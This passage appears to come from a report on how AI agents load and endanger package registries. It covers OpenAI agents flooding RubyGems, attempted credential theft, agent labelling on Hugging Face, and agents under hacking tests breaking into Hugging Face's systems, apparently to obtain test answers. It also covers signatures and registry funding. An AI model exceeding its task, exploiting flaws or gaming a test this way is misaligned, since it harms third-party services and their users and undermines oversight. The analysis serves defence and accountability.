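Press accounts differ in how firmly they attribute the attack to OpenAI's agents. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, treats the attribution as established, and the article's summary uses the word "confirm", but this refers to confirmation by the researchers, not by OpenAI. A day later, on 15 September, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, wrote that the researchers believed OpenAI's agents were responsible and that OpenAI was looking into it. OpenAI did confirm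 the wiki incident, which is easy to confuse with this one.

RubyGems published an update on the same day as the researchers' report. According to Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack*, the registry said it could not establish from its own evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. That is unsurprising, because a registry cannot see who gave an agent its task.

RubyGems also found no evidence that the attempts to steal credentials succeeded. The agents had credentials for their own accounts, so their later uploads are not evidence that they stole anyone else's. Kitts and colleagues say only that they do not know whether the attempts worked.

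In July, before anyone had publicly connected the flood to OpenAI, RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) disclosed the flaw that the agents had apparently tried to exploit. The registry's staff found no sign in their access logs that anyone had misused a credential, but the logs covered only a recent period and the flaw was years old, so earlier misuse remains possible. Affected versions of Ruby's install tool still accounted for 18 per cent of sign-ins through the tool. RubyGems cancelled the older type of credential that the flaw could expose. A thief could have used one to publish new versions of the owner's packages, but not to change existing releases.

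### What the flood cost the registry

Mend.io's monitoring flagged the first 120 or so packages on Monday 11 May. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and belongs to the RubyGems security team, removed them and began investigating how one party could publish so many so quickly. Mensfeld found a weakness in how RubyGems handled new accounts and prepared a fix for it and a related problem. Before the fix went live, the agents created many more accounts and the flood of packages grew much larger.

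On 12 May, Mensfeld announced a "major malicious attack" and wrote that the team had been working on it for hours. RubyGems first described the traffic as a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with requests to make it unusable. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, the registry planned to stay closed to new users until it tightened its limits on account creation and turned on a firewall to filter web requests.

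Nobody has published how many hours the response took. If four people spent eight hours a day on it from 12 to 16 May, that would be 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work for one person. Spending one minute on each of 2,000 packages would take another 33 hours. These figures are guesses. Some of the work would have been necessary anyway, since a spammer could have found the same weakness in account creation, but the agents' activity determined when the team had to do it.

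Existing users could still install and publish packages during the four days. The closure affected people who wanted to publish their first package, and nobody has said how many tried. It came at a bad time for Ruby Central, which had admitted that spring to being in "real financial jeopardy", according to devtake's *Ruby Central admits 'real financial jeopardy' seven months after the RubyGems takeover*.

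The mistaken belief in a human attacker lasted four months. Mend.io concluded from the repeated requests to British government websites that "Someone planned this", and suggested that the empty packages might be preparation for a later stage. That was a sensible reading in May, because a security team has to assume that an intruder who goes to so much trouble wants something valuable, so it looks for hidden victims and prepares for the next step. If the team had known that the packages were by-products of a web research task, it could have spent less time on motives and asked the company running the task to stop it.

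Instead, the agents came back twice and uploaded another 88 packages. The credential flaw also stayed open for 58 days after RubyGems closed registration, until RubyGems independently found and fixed it. Anyone else who discovered the flaw in that time could have used it.

### Whether OpenAI knew

According to Willison, the researchers report that, before they published, OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations and considers both bad. Either OpenAI could not find the incident in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents had given it reason to look, or it found the incident and decided not to tell the registry.

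There is no direct evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the RubyGems incident. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had written about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known of it for weeks. This makes it more believable that OpenAI decided to stay silent about RubyGems, but the employees were talking about the wiki.

It is also plausible that OpenAI did not know its agents were publishing software. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI's staff missed and significant gaps in the company's monitoring. A company that runs thousands of agents at once produces far more logs than people can read. If staff did not expect agents on a web research task to publish software, they may not have searched for it.

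That excuse grew weaker over the summer. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). The wiki incident and the RubyGems uploads had both happened by then. OpenAI may have meant only that no other agents had broken into another company's servers. But even to make that claim reliably, it would have needed to search its logs for unexpected activity on outside services, and a thorough search should have found thousands of package uploads. By August, its staff had examined the agents' May activity closely enough to describe the messages on Artifactory.

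According to Willison, an agent had left a comment in its code that began "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark". A simple search for the word "malicious" in code written by agents could have found it. "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, or taking data out of a system. The comment does not show that the model had a harmful aim, since the data was public and the agent may have been imitating the style of security code.

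### What OpenAI owed the registry

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software normally report it privately, so that the owner can fix it before criminals learn of it. A company whose agents have tried to exploit a flaw has at least as strong a duty to report it, because the company may be the only one that knows about it. This duty is separate from whether the company is legally liable for the damage.

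A useful notice from OpenAI would have included the accounts and packages its agents created, the dates, the weaknesses they tried to use and any credentials they received. The information about credentials matters most. RubyGems can search its incomplete logs for signs of theft, but neither it nor the researchers can determine whether the agents received any credentials. OpenAI could still find out by checking what its agents got back.

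A private message to RubyGems did not need to wait, even if OpenAI reasonably wanted to confirm the facts first and a public announcement in May could have drawn attackers to a flaw that RubyGems had not fixed. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, OpenAI contacted the company, according to Willison. RubyGems had also announced its attack publicly in May, but had not identified the attackers as agents.

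### What a contact point or a label would have changed

A contact address alone would have done little. OpenAI did not need one to reach RubyGems, whose security team was posting publicly about the attack. An emergency contact at OpenAI would have helped only if someone at RubyGems had suspected OpenAI. The letters "oai" were a clue, but they are easy to overlook among hundreds of random-looking names.

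If every request from OpenAI's agents had been labeled with the company's name and a number identifying the task, RubyGems could have blocked the accounts using that label and sent the number to OpenAI, which could have stopped the task. RubyGems would still have had to fix its account system, but it might have kept registration open for everyone else in the meantime.

The label would have to be hard to remove. An agent that writes its own programs can leave out a user-agent string or send a false one, and agents that were already getting around restrictions might well do so. An outsider could also copy OpenAI's label to avoid blame. A cryptographic signature would prevent forgery, and OpenAI could add it as traffic leaves its network, beyond the agents' reach. More simply, OpenAI could publish the network addresses its agents use, so that a registry could look up a suspicious one.

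Neither measure would cover everything that happened in May. When the agents ran code on RubyDoc.info, the resulting requests came from that service's machines and would have carried no label from OpenAI. To the councils, the requests for their agendas would have appeared to come only from a documentation service.

OpenAI could have prevented most of the trouble without help from registries. An agent looking up council meetings does not need to publish a Ruby package, so its sandbox could have allowed downloads from RubyGems and blocked uploads. Even an alert to staff would have been enough, if someone had acted on it, because the first package went up on 5 May, six days before the flood.

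## Hugging Face: agents as users and as intruders

RubyGems could not tell from its own records whose agents had flooded it in May 2026. By then Hugging Face was recording the names of many coding agents that used its Hub. Hugging Face says the Hub holds more than 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are AI apps that run on its servers. The names have been useful for studying ordinary users' agents, but they did not help in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

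### How the Hub recognises an agent

Hugging Face offers a Python library for using the Hub and a command-line program, hf, built on that library. Both look for the environment variables that coding agents set when they run commands. Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026) lists CLAUDECODE for Claude Code, CODEX_SANDBOX for Codex and a general variable, AI_AGENT, that any agent can set. When the software finds one, it adds "agent/" and the agent's name to the user-agent string of each request.

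Unlike Microsoft's .NET tool, Hugging Face's software sends the result to the service that handles the traffic. Developers can add an agent to the public list with a small pull request, and installed copies of the library pick up the change within a day.

This method can mislabel a person as an agent. Hugging Face's list uses the variable REPL_ID to identify Replit, which is an online programming environment as well as an agent. If Replit sets that variable for all its users, the Hub will label some commands that people typed themselves as coming from an agent.

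### What the agent counts show

The labels came into use on 3 April 2026. By early June, Claude Code had made 48.6 million requests to the Hub for 39,500 users, and Codex had made 36.4 million for 34,800 users. No other agent was used nearly as much. Over the two months, Claude Code averaged about 20 requests a day per user and Codex about 17. Together they made about 1.4 million requests a day, or one for every 9,500 that PyPI handles.

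Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), wrote on 20 April that most of the company's usage was coming from agents, but gave no figures. The labelled counts are not enough to confirm this, because Hugging Face did not publish the Hub's total requests with them.

Since then the company has published only each agent's share of the labelled traffic. The table gives the first three months.

| | Requests, April | May | June | Users, April | May | June |
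|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% | 54.1% | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| Codex | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Cursor's command-line agent | 9.0% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Unrecognised agents | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% | 6.2% | 54.3% | 35.2% |
| All others | 8.3% | 4.2% | 8.4% | 16.9% | 12.1% | 14.7% |

Claude Code's share of users fell by 48.3 percentage points in May, a drop of about nine tenths, while the share with an unrecognised agent rose by 48.0 points. The software probably stopped recognising Claude Code for much of that month. Hugging Face advises people to start comparisons in May because agents added detection at different times in April, but for Claude Code, May looks like a worse starting point than April.

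The shares also don't measure growth. If labelled traffic doubled while an agent's share fell from 20 to 15 per cent, that agent would be making 50 per cent more requests than before. Hugging Face says the total is growing, but not by how much.

The labels miss agents that contact the Hub directly, without the Python library. They probably also miss training scripts that an agent writes and then sends to another machine, where the agent's variables are absent. The labels can be false, like the rest of the user-agent string.

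The figures are more useful for comparing how people use different agents. In May, Cursor's command-line agent accounted for 15.4 per cent of the requests but 7.0 per cent of the users, and its average user made about three times as many requests as the average Codex user. Hugging Face interprets a gap like this as a sign that a small group is running heavy automated jobs.

### Tools redesigned for agents

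Hugging Face also uses the detected variables to change what hf prints. A person gets a coloured table cut to fit the screen, while an agent gets plain text with every value in full, because it can read dense output and might otherwise run a second command to see what was cut.

Agents also tend to rerun a command after a timeout, so Hugging Face has made many operations safe to repeat. For example, an agent can ask to create a repository that already exists without causing an error. Some commands can show how much data they would transfer before they start, which matters when a model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

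One of the changes seems a weak safeguard. When a person deletes a repository, hf asks for confirmation, but when an agent does, the command stops with an error that explains how to skip the confirmation. This prevents the program from waiting forever for an answer, but an agent that treats every error message as an instruction will skip the confirmation and delete the repository.

To test the redesigned program, Hugging Face gave agents 18 tasks, such as uploading part of a folder or creating a repository with a branch and a tag. Some agents could use hf, and others had to write their own requests or use the Python library. Each combination ran ten times, and the testers checked the results on the Hub instead of relying on the agents' reports.

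Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, succeeded 94 per cent of the time with hf and 84 per cent without it. Codex, running GPT-5.5, succeeded 93 per cent of the time with hf and 92 per cent without it. Without hf, the agents used 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens overall, and six times as many on one storage task. But when counting a dataset's rows, Codex used only about a third as many tokens without hf as with it. Agents wrongly reported success in 5 of 326 runs with hf and 21 of 326 without it.

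Hugging Face chose the tasks and made the program, so the results may be biased in its favor. The savings go mainly to users, who pay for the tokens. The test did not measure how many requests reached the Hub. Loading a short command reference cut the average task from about ten commands to seven, but largely because agents no longer had to look up help text, which hf can print without contacting the Hub.

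### Why model files are a different kind of load

A package registry mostly delivers very large numbers of small files. PyPI serves 10 petabytes over 13 billion requests a day, or about 0.8 megabytes per request. A model hub may receive far fewer requests, but a single request can be for a file of many gigabytes.

If a company starts 10,000 fresh sandboxes and each downloads a 5-gigabyte model stored as ten files, the Hub receives 100,000 requests and sends 50 terabytes. The same number of average PyPI requests would transfer about 77 gigabytes, so the models use roughly 650 times as much bandwidth. If the company kept a copy of the model on its own network, the Hub would send only 5 gigabytes, a larger saving than almost any package cache could offer for a single item.

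The Hub delivers files through Amazon's content delivery network, CloudFront. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* explains that huge files also download more slowly because, in the company's experience, CloudFront does not keep copies of them. Hugging Face recommends splitting files into pieces smaller than 200 gigabytes and accepts none above 500.

Small, frequent changes cause a different problem because the Hub keeps each repository's history in Git, as a code host does, and performance starts to suffer after a few thousand commits. An agent that saved its results every five minutes would make 288 commits a day and pass 3,000 in eleven days. Hugging Face suggests putting more files in each commit or combining the old history into one commit, although combining it permanently deletes the earlier versions.

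### Request limits

Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* sets separate five-minute allowances for downloading files, using the API and opening web pages. The limits date from September 2025, and the ones below had not changed by August 2026.

| Account | File requests | API requests | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (per IP address) | 3,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Free | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| PRO | 12,000 | 2,500 | 400 |
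| Team | 20,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
| Enterprise | 50,000 | 6,000 | 600 |
| Enterprise Plus | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

None of these limits depends on whether the client is an agent. Web pages have the lowest allowance because Hugging Face expects mostly people to open them, so an agent working through a browser would reach a limit sooner than one using hf.

The limits are high compared with the number of requests labelled agents make. A free account that used its whole file allowance all day could make 1.44 million requests, slightly more than all the labelled Claude Code and Codex users made together on an average day in spring 2026. Most people who use agents should therefore never notice the limits.

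Fleets of sandboxes are more likely to hit a limit. The 10,000 sandboxes in the example would need more than two and a half hours to make their 100,000 requests anonymously from one IP address. With an Enterprise Plus account, they could make them all in one five-minute period, if the network could carry the data. Hugging Face says the most common reason for hitting a limit is that a program has not sent the user's access token, which shows the Hub whose account it is using. Each member of an organisation gets a separate allowance.

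A fixed period allows larger bursts than the token bucket described earlier for Maven Central. A free user can make 5,000 requests just before one period ends and another 5,000 just after the next begins. The limits also count requests rather than data, so a 2-kilobyte settings file counts as much as a 200-gigabyte model file.

According to Hugging Face, newer versions of the Python library read the remaining time from a refusal and wait exactly that long before retrying. This prevents pointless retries, but if hundreds of anonymous sandboxes share one address, they will all resume at the same moment and may use up the next allowance immediately.

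### Storage rules

Storage is a much bigger expense for a model hub than for a package registry. All the files PyPI keeps, including those from deleted releases, come to about 72 terabytes. One organisation on Hugging Face's Enterprise plan can store 200 terabytes of public files, plus another terabyte for each member.

Free accounts get 100 gigabytes of private storage and "best-effort" public storage, with no guaranteed amount. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* said the public allowance was usually up to 5 terabytes for impactful work, but the company has dropped that figure. PRO accounts include up to 10 terabytes of public storage, and Team organisations 12 terabytes plus one for each member.

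In February 2026, Hugging Face's *Changelog* announced extra public storage for paying customers from $12 per terabyte a month. The Hub saves space by storing identical pieces of data only once. This helps when someone uploads a slightly changed dataset, but it can do little for a newly trained model whose weights are all different.

Hugging Face asks people who upload large files to make sure that others find them useful, as measured by signals such as likes or downloads. These signals are convenient for a company that oversees millions of repositories, but they are easy to fake, as a harmful upload showed in May 2026.

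### Harmful models and look-alike names

Loading a model can be as dangerous as installing a package. Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions to call functions, so opening one may run an attacker's code. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

Hugging Face scans uploads with an antivirus program and lists the functions that pickle files would call. But a repository may also contain ordinary scripts, and a safe file format does not protect a user who runs one.

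An attacker used such a script in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated a real OpenAI release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker kept part of the instructions on another website and could change them without touching the repository, so a scan of the uploaded files would not have found the final malware.

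The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. The number of victims is therefore unknown and probably far below 244,000.

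HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account. Their owner had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before the report, under names that suggested popular models from Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake privacy filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

A spelling check would have been of little use here. The Hub puts each model's name after its owner's, and many people legitimately publish modified copies under the original model name. Only the owner's name was suspicious, and "open-oss" is four edits away from "openai", so a filter that flags names within two edits would have missed it.

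HiddenLayer did not report any sign that an agent published or installed the fake. An agent could still install a similar one, since Spira and colleagues found that models often guess the wrong owner for a recent repository. This script's harmful part worked only on Windows, so it would have done nothing in the Linux sandboxes that many agents use.

Attackers can also exploit outdated account names. If a developer deletes an account and someone else can register its name, old programs that request a model from that address may receive the new owner's files. A program can guard against this by requesting an exact commit, whose contents a new owner cannot change. Permanently reserving the names of deleted accounts would protect programs that don't do this.

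### The July 2026 intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

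The agents reached several groups of internal servers and obtained credentials for some of the company's services. According to Hugging Face's technical report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. They also read some records of searches. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model, dataset or Space, and it checked that its own software packages were clean.

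Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock to close the weaknesses, rebuild the affected servers and replace credentials. The company then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, brought in outside investigators and advised users to change their access tokens. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

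Staff used AI models to analyze the records, and say this took hours instead of days. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to Forlini, but those refused much of the work because the records contained many real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack. That is sensible advice for a company with its own computing hardware, but much harder to follow for a registry with one infrastructure engineer.

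When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew which model was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found during an internal investigation. OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident only when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

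Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

### Labels and signatures

Voluntary labels work as long as agents' users have no reason to remove them. Labelled agents on the Hub now get more suitable output and no penalty. If Hugging Face gave them lower limits, users could avoid those limits by clearing one environment variable, and the company would lose its usage data.

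An intruder has a reason to leave the label out from the start. A missing label does not look suspicious, because people, older versions of the library and every program that contacts the Hub directly send requests without one.

Signed identities would at least stop outsiders from using a false name. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google have drafted a method for this. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, took it up in 2026, but it is not yet a standard. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that an agent's provider create a pair of mathematically linked keys, keep the private key secret and publish the public one at a web address it controls.

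The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's web address and an expiry time. The receiving service fetches the public key from that address to check the signature, and can keep the key for later requests. Someone without the private key cannot produce a valid new signature, whereas anyone can type "agent/codex" into a user-agent string.

An eavesdropper might still copy a signed request and resend it. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If a signature covers only the name of the receiving website, someone who copies it can attach it to any other request to that site until it expires. A provider can prevent this by also signing the type of request and the exact address requested.

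A valid signature proves only that someone with the right key signed the request. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission for its actions. A provider with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major say the method is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate. A service could then notice when a signed agent behaved differently from its description.

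The method suits agents that run on their provider's servers better than coding agents on users' laptops. If Anthropic or OpenAI put a shared private key in every copy of its software, someone would soon extract it. Each user could have a separate key, but the Hub's access tokens already identify the account behind a request, so a signature would mainly add proof of which company's agent was using the account.

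Signatures would probably not have helped in July, because the intruders were working from machines outside OpenAI's network, like the RubyGems agents that ran code on RubyDoc.info. Hugging Face would have received unsigned requests from them, as it does from most of its legitimate users. A hub could treat unsigned requests more strictly once most ordinary software signs its requests, but doing so earlier would mainly block harmless programs. For now, the Hub has to protect itself by limiting what any account or uploaded file can do, whether or not an agent is behind it.

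## Who should pay: donations, paid access, public money and liability

Fees from paying customers help cover Hugging Face's security work. Most nonprofit registries have no paying customers and have been trying to find some since September 2025.

### From an open letter to a pledge

The campaign began on 23 September 2025 with an open letter from eight organisations, including the Python Software Foundation, the Rust Foundation and Sonatype. They complained that a handful of organisations carried most of the registries' costs, while most large commercial users contributed nothing. In the text that the Eclipse Foundation republished, they proposed that companies fund registries in proportion to their use, heavy users pay for better performance or reliability, and registries sell extras such as usage statistics. They wrote that the situation was "not (yet) a crisis".

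Besides automation, the signatories complained about companies that use public registries to distribute software that works only with their own paid products. This saves the companies the expense of a delivery network. The signatories did not call the practice wrong, but they wanted such companies to share the cost.

The letter led to no immediate changes. The Rust Foundation promised six to twelve months of consultation about crates.io and said it had not yet decided how to tell individual users from commercial ones.

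Twelve organisations, including Ruby Central, signed a second letter on 6 May 2026. By then they were asking for paying customers instead of donors. According to OpenSSF, they put the registries' costs at "millions of dollars per year" and called a "click charge" on downloads tempting, but did not propose one. They also announced a working group under the Linux Foundation. The OpenJS Foundation lists the group's aims as developing funding models, sharing information about threats, drafting standard terms for registries, and explaining the problem to the public. Each registry can still choose how to raise money.

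On 16 September 2026 the companies on OpenSSF's governing board responded with a pledge, writing that they supported sustainable funding models and "intend to participate in them as enterprise customers". *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) lists GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype among the signers. Three of those five already pay for a registry, because GitHub runs npm, Microsoft runs NuGet and Sonatype runs Maven Central.

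That sentence states an intention without binding anyone to pay, and it names no sum, date or registry. It may still help a manager justify registry fees in next year's budget, or help a registry open negotiations with a signer.

Some signers were paying registries run by others before the pledge. Google was one of the first customers of Open VSX, the registry of code editor extensions, in April. Sonatype had become a sponsor of Packagist, the PHP registry. These payments therefore don't show that the pledge has brought in new money. A contract signed after 16 September with a registry that had no paying customers before, such as PyPI, would be better evidence.

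The campaign has also come to blame agents more. In 2025 the registries wrote that AI was making an existing problem worse. In the pledge, the board attributed the growth in downloads mostly to coding agents, but OpenSSF gave no measurement to support that. If agents do cause most of the growth, the companies that sell them are obvious candidates to pay. If most of it still comes from ordinary build systems, banks, retailers and other firms that write software for their own use should pay most of the bill.

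### What a registry costs

A registry the size of crates.io, with about 125 billion downloads a year, costs $5 million to $8 million a year to run, according to Machine Herald (2026). That works out to $40 to $64 per million downloads. The site attributes the annual figure to Alpha-Omega, but an AI model wrote the article, so these numbers are best treated as rough.

In a January 2026 talk, Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, said that seven people ran what was evidently the same registry. Alpha-Omega funded two of them, and the rest were volunteers. Two salaries cannot account for $5 million, so the estimate presumably includes the value of donated services and perhaps of unpaid work.

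Other services have given figures that are easier to interpret, though they cover different things.

| Service | Reported or implied cost | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry the size of crates.io | $5 million to $8 million a year | For crates.io: Fastly, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Huawei, AWS and Alpha-Omega |
| RubyGems | $275,000 to $550,000 a year | Businesses, members and donors |
| Open VSX | Eight full-time engineers, plus servers and bandwidth | Paying customers, AWS and members of the Eclipse Foundation |
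| Drupal's infrastructure | About $3 million a year | Sponsors, donors, conference income and donated services |

The RubyGems range comes from a fundraising plan described in *Open Source infrastructure deserves a business model*, an essay by Dries Buytaert, who created the website system Drupal. Ruby Central asked businesses for $2,500 to $5,000 a year each and needed about 110 of them to cover the registry's operations. Drupal's figure covers code hosting and automated tests as well as packages.

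PyPI pays nothing for bandwidth because Fastly donates it. When members of Winser's audience suggested mirrors, which are copies of a registry run by other organisations, Winser replied that these would reduce a bandwidth bill PyPI does not have. A commenter on Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security* (2026) proposed sharing packages over BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another. That has the same drawback, and it would also remove a registry's strongest reason for asking heavy users to pay.

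The larger need is for staff. Mike Milinkovich, who heads the Eclipse Foundation, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that security had raised Open VSX's costs more than traffic had. For its first five years, the registry waited for users to report anything suspicious and then took it down. That was no longer acceptable once programmers at large companies depended on the registry. The foundation had one person working on Open VSX in mid-2025 and eight a year later.

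Winser estimated that 25 to 30 people run all the public registries. Hiring another 30 would cost $6 million a year, assuming $200,000 each including taxes and benefits. Any of dozens of technology companies could easily pay that alone, but it is difficult to get a particular one to do it.

### Downloads against flat funding

The OpenSSF board wrote that downloads grow by 30 to 50 per cent a year while funding stays flat. At a yearly growth rate *g*, downloads double in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table also includes the 2025 growth rates of Maven Central (19 per cent) and npm (65 per cent).

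| Yearly growth | Time for downloads to double | Funding per download after three years, if total funding is flat |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 4.0 years | 59% of today's |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 46% |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 30% |
| 65% | 1.4 years | 22% |

The last column overstates the shortage, because a registry does not need twice the money to serve twice the downloads.

The number of uploads is a better guide to how much work the registries will have. They expect uploads to rise to three to five times the current number as AI tools find more vulnerabilities to fix. PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. If reports grew in proportion to uploads, its one full-time safety engineer and a few volunteers would face 6,000 to 10,000 a year. Better scanners could reduce that number, but they would also need people to build and maintain them.

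### Donations, cloud credits and grants

Donated services from Fastly, AWS and Google Cloud have allowed the small foundation behind PyPI to serve thirteen billion requests a day. But if one sponsor left, replacing its services would cost the foundation tens of thousands of dollars a month, according to dri.es.

Cloud companies have practical reasons to donate credits. Their customers' builds would fail without PyPI, and spare capacity costs a cloud company less than its list price. Credits also let them control the size of the gift. But credits cannot pay salaries. Sonatype wrote that "people cannot be cached" in *Walking the Walk on Package Registry Sustainability*, which announced its sponsorship of Packagist.

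Companies that could easily afford to donate still have a reason to leave it to others. Suppose a registry needs $6 million a year and saves each of 20 companies $1 million. If each contributes $300,000, each comes out $700,000 ahead. But a company that stops paying while the other 19 make up the difference keeps the whole $1 million. Economists call this free riding, and it can happen whenever people can use a service without paying.

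The Eclipse Foundation asked for donations before it began to charge. Its marketing chief, Thabang Mashologu, told Open Source Security that this approach did not scale and that companies cut donations and memberships first when money was short. Some had also closed the open source departments that used to approve such spending. Milinkovich added that many large companies find it easier to pay an invoice than to donate, because a manager who depends on a service can approve a bill for it.

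Grants can pay for people. Alpha-Omega, which is backed by Amazon, Citi, Google and Microsoft, has awarded more than $20 million in over 70 grants since 2022, according to Alpha-Omega's *The Economics of Package Registries and Why It Matters*. Its yearly budget of just over $7 million would pay for about one registry the size of crates.io, but it also has to cover many projects besides registries. Because the backers decide each year whether to continue, Alpha-Omega budgets two years ahead for the people it funds, so that they would not lose their jobs immediately if a backer withdrew.

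AI companies have begun to give money too. The Register's *Open source isn't a tip jar* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS, GitHub, Google and Microsoft as donors to open source, and Briefly's summary of the article puts the total at $12.5 million. The article compares this with the donors' combined market value of $7.7 trillion, but market value is a poor measure of what a company can spend in a year. By Machine Herald's estimate, $12.5 million would run one large registry for one and a half to two and a half years. If the money went to a registry, it would be a real help but not a permanent solution.

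The main objection to such grants is that the amount doesn't depend on use. A company that gives $2 million pays the same whether its agents download each package once or ten thousand times, so the grant gives it no reason to set up a cache. Large donors may also gain influence. Buytaert argues that whoever pays for infrastructure ends up controlling it, and points to WordPress, whose infrastructure depends mostly on one company, Automattic.

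Another scheme, the Open Source Pledge, tries to make donations more regular by asking companies for $2,000 a year for each programmer they employ. It has raised $7.2 million, according to RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), which equals one year's suggested payment for 3,600 programmers. Companies choose the recipients and pay them directly, mostly maintainers or foundations they already know by name. Registries are easy to overlook because a program's list of dependencies doesn't include them.

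### Paid service levels at Open VSX

Open VSX has gone further than any other foundation-run registry in charging its users. It began as a side project six years ago, because Microsoft's terms allow only Microsoft products to use the extension marketplace for its VS Code editor. Many new AI coding tools started as modified copies of VS Code, and their makers set them up to download extensions from Open VSX.

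Milinkovich said the service took five years to reach 50 million downloads a month and another year to reach about 100 million. Three months later the figure was 300 million, and by June 2026 it was 600 million. When the service had an outage in July 2025, companies that depended on it but had never contacted the foundation began to call.

AWS invested in Open VSX, a move that the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* calls strategic. *AWS to Help Fund Open VSX Registry Hosted by Eclipse Foundation* reports that the investment did not result from the registries' open letter, and Milinkovich said that Open VSX still needed other sources of money.

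In April 2026 the foundation launched a paid version, the Open VSX Managed Registry, with AWS, Google and Cursor as its first customers. Customers use the same servers as everyone else, but their contract promises 99.95 per cent availability, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. They get credits if the foundation misses that target, as well as technical support and a dashboard showing their usage.

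The Eclipse Foundation bases its prices on how many requests per second a customer makes over a sustained period. Its launch announcement (2026) gives no amounts and refers potential customers to a pricing page and a sales team. Individual developers and open source projects pay nothing, and the foundation keeps a list of projects that its limits must not block.

The foundation has concentrated on companies that make more than three requests a second. That rate comes to 10,800 requests an hour, which is more than any individual programmer is likely to need. It is still only about 259,000 a day, or 0.13 per cent of the 200 million requests that Open VSX has received on its busiest days.

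This arrangement doesn't require anyone to identify which requests come from agents. If a Cursor user runs many agents that install extensions, Cursor pays for the traffic. The Eclipse Foundation's *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* also clarifies Mashologu's claim that agents make 20 times as many requests as people. The claim refers to one developer who directs dozens of agents and may put as much load on the registry as twenty or more traditional users, not to agents' share of total traffic.

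The rate limits give heavy users a reason to sign a paid contract. A company that exceeds them has to pay, reduce its traffic or run its own copy of the registry. Without the limits, it could use the same servers for free and accept the risk of an outage. The foundation says nobody in the wider community has complained since the limits took effect.

Other registries would find this hard to copy. About 20 companies at most account for most of Open VSX's use, and the foundation could identify them from its logs. Their products don't work properly without the registry, and Microsoft's terms leave them few alternatives. Sonatype, by contrast, has often been unable to tell which company is behind an address until it blocks that address.

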